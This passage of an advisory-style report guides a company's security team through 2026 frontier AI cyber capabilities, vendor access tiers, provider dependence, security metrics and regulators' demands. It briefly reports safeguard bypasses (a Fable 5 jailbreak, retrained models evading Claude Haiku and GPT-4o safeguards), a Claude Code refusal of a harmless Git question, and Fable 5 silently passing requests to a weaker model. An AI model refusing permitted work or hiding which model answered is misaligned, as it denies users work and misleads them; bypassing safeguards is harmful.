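| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Opus 4.8 answers | Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July, after a limited preview | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | Its safeguards didn't stop testers | No approval needed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals, mostly in the higher Daybreak tier |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By October | None without approval | Depends on the tier |
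| GPT-6.2 Astra | By November | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals, in the higher Daybreak tier only |

A model's general release date is therefore a poor guide to when criminals will get its hacking skills. To estimate that, a security team should watch for open-weight releases and for reports that someone has broken a closed model's safeguards.

### How the April forecasts turned out

In April, forecasters typically expected other developers to match Mythos Preview within months and open-weight models to do so within a year. Palo Alto Networks predicted that attackers would have access in six months, but by 7 May it expected this to take much less time.

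Other developers caught up about as quickly as expected, though whether a rival had "matched" Mythos Preview by July depends on the test. SC Media UK reported that GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first previewed in late June, had surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the benchmark of Chrome flaws. But according to Fortune (2026), when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but never produced a working one. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below its "Critical" level, which Astra reached in September.

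The forecast about open-weight models runs until April 2027 and is half right so far. Kimi K3 can complete AISI's simulated company network, though less reliably than Mythos Preview. However, it failed to build a full exploit for any of the Chrome flaws. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, so anyone can now use the model. The American centre CAISI judged another open model, GLM-5.2, similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. On CAISI's own software-engineering test, GLM-5.2 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6. Hacktron's PHP2Shell experiment suggests that open models were still behind at writing exploits in October.

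Palo Alto Networks' six months ended in early October, but the company never said whether "access" meant access to Mythos itself, a similar closed model or an open-weight one. Later that month, attackers using DeepSeek and Kimi broke into Palo Alto Networks' own firewalls. The break-in doesn't clearly confirm the company's prediction, because people probably did the hardest work. Newer versions of both models failed the first step of Hacktron's test.

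A forecast is more useful if it includes the test that will show whether it was right. For example, a team could predict that by April 2027 an open-weight model will complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network in at least three of ten attempts. AISI publishes such results, so the team can check the forecast without relying on a vendor's impression.

### What tiered access means for an ordinary company

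OpenAI's Daybreak programme has tiers called Blue and Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access.

| Level | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Secure code review, threat modelling, patching | The same, plus finding flaws in one's own code and triaging alerts |
| Entry tier | Blue, for malware analysis, incident response and checking patches; individuals may apply | Defense Access; individuals may apply |
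| Offensive testing | Red, for authorised penetration tests and exploit work; businesses only | Red Team Access; organisations only |
| Highest | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval on top of Red | Specialized Access, after a detailed review with the US government |

The food manufacturer can do most of its planned work without approval, including the first scan of its ordering site. It runs into safeguards when a developer asks for a working exploit to confirm a finding, or when an analyst asks what a suspicious file does. Safeguards also block some harmless requests. In April, the security practitioner Helton (2026) described one in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Helton had asked Claude Code for interesting patterns in the new configuration options of Git, the program developers use to track changes to code, and the tool refused, citing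 violative cyber content.

The manufacturer should apply for an entry tier before it has an incident, because it will be too late to apply once an analyst finds that the model won't examine a malicious file. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check and an eligibility decision, after which an administrator must enable the extra permissions.

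Applicants can fail for reasons they can't change. Anthropic considers whether it can verify an organisation's identity, whether its main business fits a programme built for defensive work, and what legal environment it operates in. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Spending more may not help, because a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee admission at OpenAI.

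Companies that leave security to an outside provider face another limit. OpenAI doesn't let approved users extend Daybreak to their customers, and refers firms that want to do so to a partner programme. Anthropic lets managed services apply, with a separate application for each service. The manufacturer should ask its IT provider which approvals it holds for customer work, since the provider's own approval doesn't cover the manufacturer's systems.

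Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that being admitted by a vendor does not make a company ready. The vendor checks who the applicant is, what it plans to do and how its staff sign in. A company could pass all of these checks and still take 43 days to fix a flaw on the KEV list. OpenAI advises new customers to name the person who will run their first task and the person who will review it, which is a good habit for any AI work.

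Admission also makes an account more attractive to thieves, because the model refuses fewer of its requests. Anthropic gives Defense Access users until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant sign-in and stop using API keys, the long passwords that let programs call the model. Until then, each key expires after seven days, so a nightly scan that uses one will fail within a week unless someone renews the key. The manufacturer needs only two or three approved users and should list each account in its register.

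A writer at Lawfare thinks it is too late to contain offensive AI capabilities, because free models are now extremely useful for many offensive tasks. Restrictions still seem to slow attackers who are writing new exploits, but they also slow defenders. A criminal using Kimi K3 may get help that the manufacturer's analyst can't get from a default model, and an entry tier of access removes part of that disadvantage. A company that isn't admitted can still carry out nearly everything in the frameworks, because patching, segmentation and passkeys don't require a restricted model.

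### Depending on one provider

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It couldn't verify users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after a suspension of 19 days by McCann's count (*Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026).

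Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, but a weaker model can't always do the same work. A reviewer at ServeTheHome had a development workflow "stopped in its tracks" because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it. The restrictions also ended sooner for some US organisations, which the government approved to use Mythos 5 on 26 June while Anthropic was still negotiating access for international partners. Companies outside the United States should therefore plan for losing an American model that their American competitors can still use. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

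Changes to a provider's policies are less dramatic than a suspension and easier to miss.

- **Safeguards.** To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.
- **Which model answers.** Fable 5 at first passed some requests about AI development to a weaker model without telling the user, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic promised more transparency after a backlash. A company should record which model answered each request, or it may blame its own instructions for poor work.
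- **Default settings.** With earlier OpenAI models, a program that didn't specify a Daybreak tier got the highest one available to it. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, OpenAI applies standard refusals instead. A script that worked with the old model may start refusing after an upgrade.
- **What a tier includes.** In August Daybreak Blue covered OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack. By late November the flagship was GPT-6.2 Astra, and Blue members got only standard safeguards on it.
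- **Data.** Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, with few exceptions. A company that promised its customers that no supplier would store their data may have to change either the promise or the model.

Prices can change in either direction. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. A code scan that uses 500 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens would cost $6,000 at those rates and over $12,000 at Mythos Preview's. But Anthropic included Fable 5 in subscriptions only for an initial period and then charged for it separately, so a team that relied on it needed a new budget.

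The remedy is a substitute model that the team has already tested. Buying the same model through another company isn't enough, because the developer's restrictions can still apply. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tells customers that any cyber blocks they encounter with Claude come from Anthropic. An open-weight model is the hardest to lose because, as AISI points out, its developer can't change or withdraw copies that people already have. Running one may be difficult, though. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the model), far too many for an office server, so the manufacturer would have to rent it from a host or choose a smaller model.

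Suppose the manufacturer tests a substitute model on the 2,000 alerts from its two-week pilot. Its usual model missed one of the 20 attacks and passed 199 alerts to analysts. The substitute misses four and passes on 400. At ten minutes each, the analysts' reading time rises from 33 hours to 67, more than three extra hours every working day. While using the substitute, the team should lengthen the list of alerts that a model may never close, for example by adding every alert about the packing line. It can prepare the longer list only if it tests the substitute before the usual model becomes unavailable.

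### When to review the plan

The plan should include a short list of assumptions about models, separate from the controls. Each assumption needs a source, a date and the event that would end it. One entry for the manufacturer might read: "Criminals can't build new browser exploits with free models. Source: UK and US government tests, July 2026. Ends when an open-weight model exploits several of the Chrome flaws to run its own code." The entry should also list the changes to make when the assumption ends, such as shortening the browser update deadline and blocking unknown websites on the computers that control orders.

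Someone then checks each new release against the list, which should take about ten minutes. If no assumption changes, they write down the date and stop. If one does, the team repeats only the tests related to it.

| Trigger | Example from 2026 | What to re-test |
|---|---|---|
| A developer or government tester puts a model in a higher capability tier | OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" | Scenarios with well-funded attackers, and the most exposed code, using the best model available to the company |
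| An open-weight model matches an ability that only closed ones had | Kimi K3 completes the simulated company network | Scenarios with ordinary criminals, routes from the office to the plant, response at night |
| A provider changes a safeguard, default or access tier | Fable 5's new classifier | Twenty routine security requests, noting refusals and which model answered |
| A provider replaces the model behind one of the company's agents | OpenAI removes its GPT-5.5-Cyber preview from the API on 1 February 2027 | Injection attempts, test attacks for alert triage, the agent's permissions and running cost |
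| A provider withdraws a model or raises its price | The June suspension | The substitute, the manual fallback and the spending limits |
| Attackers get past a control the plan counts as a barrier | The firewall break-ins in October | Every system that relied on that control |

The manufacturer could take its routine requests from the previous quarter's work, such as reviewing the login code, explaining a suspicious email attachment and checking a patch. Running the same 20 requests each time shows whether a change in refusals affects the company's work. The team should also run them after every upgrade, because a newer model may be better at finding flaws but refuse more often to help confirm them.

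If the manufacturer had used these triggers since April, Kimi K3 and the firewall break-ins would have led to real changes in its plan. Astra would have justified another scan of the ordering site but no new scenario, because a state-backed group still has little reason to attack a food company. Fable 5's release in June would have taken ten minutes to review, since Anthropic kept the model's hacking skills from the public. A defence supplier would have done more work after Astra, including checking whether a single browser exploit on an engineer's laptop could give an attacker access to its designs.

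The team should still review the whole list every three months, because some assumptions fail without an announcement. The owner also needs to read the providers' help pages, since OpenAI uses them to explain which Daybreak tier covers which model.

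## Checking that the work has been done

A company can complete a readiness checklist and still be easy to break into, because many items require only that something exist. Bitsight's checklist, for example, was designed to be objectively verifiable and includes "Documented playbooks for machine-speed exposure events". An auditor can confirm in a minute that the document exists, but someone has to call the duty engineer at 3 a.m. to find out whether they can follow it at that hour.

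Auditors generally trust a test they run themselves more than a record, and a record more than somebody's word. Suppose a director of the food manufacturer asks whether the company can patch its ordering site within a day. The head of IT can say yes, or show a policy that requires it. The timed record of October's PHP update is better evidence. The best evidence comes from an auditor choosing a server without warning and watching an engineer update it, then restore the old version.

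The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries. It also found that many internal audit teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI. A board whose audit team lacks them may have to pay an outside tester for an independent view.

*Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), from APRA and Australia's markets regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), also has a short table that pairs questions for directors with evidence. The paper came out of nine roundtables that the two regulators held together. They treat it as a priority gap if directors would debate a key decision for the first time during an incident. They also look for signs that frontier AI has changed a firm's governance, risk appetite or spending. A board that has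 approved a readiness strategy but moved no money or staff would fail that test.

The people checking can see different things, so they should ask for different evidence.

| Who is checking | Main difficulty | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Its reports come from the people it is checking | Every patch that missed its deadline, with the reason |
| Auditor | The company usually supplies the list of systems to sample | A sample drawn from an outside search |
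| Regulator | It sees each firm only occasionally | Timed results of a drill, including what failed |
| Customer | It can't look inside the supplier | The date and scope of the last intruder test, and the number of serious findings still open |

### Five measures and how people game them

| Measure | How to compute it | How people game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to patch exposed systems | Time from the release of a fix to its confirmed installation on each internet-facing system | Start the clock when someone opens a ticket, or leave out unpatched systems |
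| Share of systems inventoried | Of the systems an independent search finds, the share already on the list | Build the list and run the search with the same tool |
| Detection coverage | Test attacks that led an analyst to act, divided by all test attacks | Count detection rules instead of tests, or warn the analysts |
| Time to contain | Time from the intruder's first action to the loss of their last access | Start at the alert, or stop when the first machine is offline |
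| How far a test intruder gets | The furthest system reached from a fixed starting point, and the hours taken | Narrow the scope, shorten the test or forbid the important systems |

Patching comes first because attackers increasingly get in through software flaws. According to CMS's *AI and cyber risk* (2026), Verizon's May 2026 report found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, a route that overtook stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years.

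An average patching time can hide the systems that matter most. Suppose 40 of the manufacturer's exposed systems need a fix. Staff patch 34 of them in ten hours each, and the other six are still unpatched after 30 days. The average for completed patches is ten hours, but the six unpatched systems account for 93% of the total exposure (180 of about 194 system-days). The board should see the share of systems patched by the deadline (85% if the deadline is 24 hours) and how long the oldest unpatched system has been exposed.

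The inventory figure is hard to compute because nobody knows how many systems are missing, but a method ecologists use to count fish works here too. Suppose the inventory lists 80 exposed systems, and an independent search finds 50, of which 40 are on the list. The search found half of the listed systems. If it also found half of the unlisted ones, there are about 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100 systems, so the list is missing about 20, including ten that the search also missed. Forgotten machines may be harder to find than listed ones, in which case the true total is higher.

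Detection coverage depends on what counts as detection. The manufacturer could report 75% (attacks logged), 42% (attacks that raised an alert) or 25% (attacks an analyst acted on) from the same 12 Atomic Red Team tests. Only the last figure counts attacks that somebody would have stopped. Testers should choose the attacks from the company's threat scenarios, because a team that chooses its own tests tends to repeat the ones it passes.

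Reported containment times vary just as much. Say an intruder logs in at 10 p.m. on Friday. An analyst reads the alert at 8 a.m. on Saturday and isolates the laptop 15 minutes later, but the intruder has a second account, which the team disables at noon on Sunday. The company could report a containment time of 15 minutes, although the intruder had access for 38 hours.

The intruder test is the most informative of the five because it checks the other controls together. The tester should start from an ordinary office laptop, with a named target such as the order database. A single failed attempt is weak evidence that the controls work, because an attacker who succeeds in 30% of attempts will fail one test 70% of the time and three in a row about a third of the time.

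AI makes repeated tests affordable. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and markets, warn that annual penetration tests and compliance audits may not be enough against attackers who adapt continuously. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) suggests moving towards continuous checks where possible. The manufacturer should still keep an automated tester away from the packing line while it is running, and test the route to the line during a planned stop. If it never tests that route, the measure leaves out its worst scenario.

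Staff who have to meet a one-day patching target may skip the check that prevents an outage, so the report should also show how many outages patches caused.

### What a maturity score is worth

Companies place themselves in Bitsight's five-stage model with no outside check, and the stages describe what Bitsight thinks a good programme does. At the fourth stage, a company's board reports use "objective external metrics". That is a fair requirement, but it also describes the ratings Bitsight sells. The Marsh McLennan correlation supports those ratings but not the stages.

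APRA and ASIC refer firms to a government alternative, the Essential Eight maturity model from the Australian Signals Directorate. It covers eight basic measures, such as patching and backups, and its levels run from zero to three, with higher levels meant to protect against more capable attackers. A company can assess itself or hire an assessor. The levels are easier to test than Bitsight's stages because they set specific requirements, but a company that meets those requirements can still be breached.

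Bank supervisors can inspect a firm before they score it, which makes it harder for the firm to overstate its security. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) found deficiencies at 92% of lenders in its latest review and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. The scores may be accurate, but when most banks score poorly, a poor score can't do much to predict which of them will have a breach. Malicious acts also made up a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro-zone banks from January 2025 to September 2026, and most of those had a small impact, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). About a fifth of the incidents began at outside providers, so a score that covers only the bank's own systems misses a large source of incidents.

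A single score can also hide a weak spot. If the manufacturer's office is at Bitsight's third stage and the packing line is at the first, an average would be wrong for both. The company should score each critical service separately and report the lowest result.

### The 90-day promise to the board

The Cloud Security Alliance's board briefing asks directors to back a 90-day programme, starting with more staff, and promises that this will return the company's risk to "pre-Mythos levels". A deadline helps a CISO get a budget approved, but this promise is hard to keep, and checking whether it has been kept is even harder.

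Whether a company can keep it depends on how slow the company was before. Suppose the manufacturer's exposed systems used to have ten serious flaws a year, and attackers took 20 days to exploit each one. Now the systems have 30 a year, and attackers take one day.

| Time to patch before April | Exposed days a year before | Exposed days now, patching in 3 days | Exposed days now, patching in 1 day |
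|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 43 days | 230 | 60 | 0 |

The slow company ends up safer than it was in March even if it takes three days to apply each patch. The company that used to patch in 15 days has to get down to one day, with three times as many patches, to be as safe as it was before.

Patching addresses only part of the risk. The alliance's timetable allows six months to divide up a flat network, so on day 90 an intruder with a stolen password may reach as much as before. The models also keep improving. By 13 July, ninety days after the briefing's release, Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026), the ECB's head of banking supervision, told banks' chief executives to expect a long-term shift. In *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment*, Data Protection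 Report (2026) likewise expects the heightened threat to become the new normal.

Few companies could check the promise anyway, because they didn't measure their risk in March. A CISO can give directors something firmer by measuring now and committing to specific results. The manufacturer's page might look like this, with invented figures for the targets:

| Measure | Day 0 | Target for day 90 |
|---|---|---|
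| Exposed systems patched within 24 hours | 34 of 40 | All, or taken offline |
| Exposed systems missing from the inventory | 10 found, about 20 estimated | None found in two searches |
| Test attacks an analyst acted on | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Time to contain an intruder over a weekend | 38 hours | 4 hours |
| Test intruder starting from an office laptop | Reaches the packing line | Fails in five attempts |

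Directors can then see which targets the company missed and decide whether to pay for more work or accept the risk.

### What regulators asked for in 2026

Financial supervisors mostly applied existing rules. In its April letter, APRA told firms to patch promptly, keep an inventory of AI tools and have workable fallbacks where AI supports critical operations. It found that few firms had tested how they would replace a critical AI provider, and it threatened enforcement against firms that manage AI risks badly. The law firm Ashurst reports that ASIC told firms in a letter of 8 May to strengthen their defences urgently and not to wait for advanced AI tools.

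In May, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Bank of England and Treasury issued a joint statement telling firms to act on governance, vulnerabilities, third parties, protection, and response and recovery, and to consider whether they have appropriate insurance. According to its closing note, the statement introduces no new expectations.

The New York Department of Financial Services published two letters on 21 May. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* describes one as a list of measures for a period of heightened threat and the other as advice on frontier models. The recommendations include handling vulnerabilities faster, mapping outside dependencies and having people oversee AI-written code.

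The ECB asked for the most. On 7 July Buch told the banks it supervises directly to submit an action plan by 31 October, with concrete measures, resources, responsible people and dates. The plans have to cover faster patching, better monitoring and suppliers' readiness in the short term, and replacing outdated systems in the longer term. Pape (2026) reported in *ECB tells banks* that the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley have to comply too. To free up staff, Buch postponed the banks' annual IT risk questionnaire from September to February 2027. Other regulators could do the same, since the staff who fill in questionnaires are often the ones who should be fixing systems.

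A plan doesn't show that the work has been done, and the ECB seems to recognise this. In November it was assessing the plans and intended to share good practices with the industry, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). ABC Color's *El BCE advierte a bancos que el impacto de los conflictos tardará* (2026) reported that the ECB's priorities for 2027 to 2029 include on-site inspections of cybersecurity and supplier risk, and an assessment of how banks have responded to AI-based threats.

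The ESAs' statement of 31 July applies to a wider group of financial firms. It asks them to revise the metrics and tolerances they use to decide how much risk to accept, though its annex of suggested actions adds no legal requirements. The ESAs also expect to examine in 2027 how well critical technology providers are prepared. Outside finance, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, planned to publish guidance by the end of 2026, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026). The guidance would cover how AI companies can give European organisations access to advanced models for defence.

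The manufacturer has no financial supervisor, but it can use the ECB's four requirements for a plan because a large customer or insurer may well ask for the same things.

### Whether cheap scanning raises the legal standard

Guidance that creates no new duty can still affect how a regulator or court judges a company after a breach. Today's General Counsel's *NY Financial Regulator Issues New Cyber Threat Guidance on AI Risks* advises firms to treat the New York letters as a sign of what supervisors will enforce, and advises lawyers to check whether a client's acquisition target has dealt with frontier AI risks. Linklaters' *What Claude Mythos means for financial services firms' operational resilience* predicts that regulators will use existing rules to hold senior managers accountable.

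A more ambitious argument is that cheap AI scanning raises the standard of reasonable care, which courts use to decide whether someone was negligent. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose an AI scan of the ordering site would cost the manufacturer £6,000, including checks and fixes, and cut the yearly chance of a £1 million breach from 3% to 1%. The scan would reduce the expected loss by £20,000 a year, so a court might find it careless to skip it. Skipping the same search was easier to defend when it took £60,000 of consultants' time.

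A company that doesn't scan may not be able to defend itself by showing that its competitors don't either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeal court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most of the industry didn't supply radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

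The argument is weaker than it looks if it counts only the cost of the scan. If checking and fixing the findings cost £40,000, the manufacturer would spend more than the expected loss it prevents, at least in the first year. Scanning also creates evidence. A customer who sues after a breach could ask for the list of findings and point to a serious flaw the company knew about and left open. Regulators have mostly emphasised the basics. A company that ignored a flaw on KEV for 43 days would have a harder time defending itself than one that patched promptly but never used a model to read its code.

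The case for scanning is strongest for firms that write internet-facing software, and it gets stronger as their peers start scanning. The European Banking Authority reports that financial institutions already use AI, including frontier models, to find weaknesses in their systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026). A company that decides not to scan should write down the date, the reason and what it did instead.

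### Whether following a framework reduces incidents

In March 2026, Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, acknowledged that nobody had yet run large, long-term studies comparing incident rates under different kinds of framework. He thought the field was too young for a controlled comparison. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* quotes him on AIUC-1, a standard for securing AI agents, so he was not talking about the Mythos-era frameworks, which came out later, in April.

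Koyejo bases his case for detailed technical standards on an analogy and laboratory results. He argues that specific controls that auditors can check, such as multi-factor sign-in, reduced breaches in a way that general policy commitments did not. His lab also found that attackers who retrained models got past the built-in safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%. These results are a good reason to add controls outside the model, but they don't show that companies that adopt a standard have fewer incidents. Early adopters report faster purchasing and easier audits, which are separate benefits. Virtue AI, a company Koyejo co-founded, published a case study of such controls at the investment firm AllianceBernstein.

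Two sources give a rough idea of how much companies have done, though neither counts those that have completed a readiness framework. In the AIUC-1 Consortium's briefing, 80% of surveyed organisations reported risky behaviour by their agents, and only 21% of executives had complete visibility of what agents could do and access. The consortium promotes its own standard, and Help Net Security's article doesn't give the sample sizes. The Australian roundtables, which weren't promoting a product, involved over 600 people from more than 380 organisations. Participants described high awareness of the risk but only limited defensive AI that they could govern, measure and expand. Firms that attend a regulator's roundtable are probably more engaged than most, so the average firm may have done less.

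Testing whether following a framework reduces breaches would take hundreds of companies. If 10% of companies without a framework have a serious breach each year, and following one halves that rate, researchers would need about 430 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. They would also have to adjust for money and staff, since companies that adopt frameworks tend to have more of both, and for monitoring, since better monitoring finds breaches that other companies would miss.

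Researchers could study the effect of the ECB's action plans by comparing banks just above and just below €30 billion in assets, because the ECB directly supervises mainly banks above that line and leaves smaller ones to national authorities. Some national authorities may have asked smaller banks for similar plans, which would make any effect harder to detect. There are also too few banks near the line for breaches to show much, but researchers could compare patching times and the results of intruder tests, which every bank can produce each year whether or not anyone attacks it.
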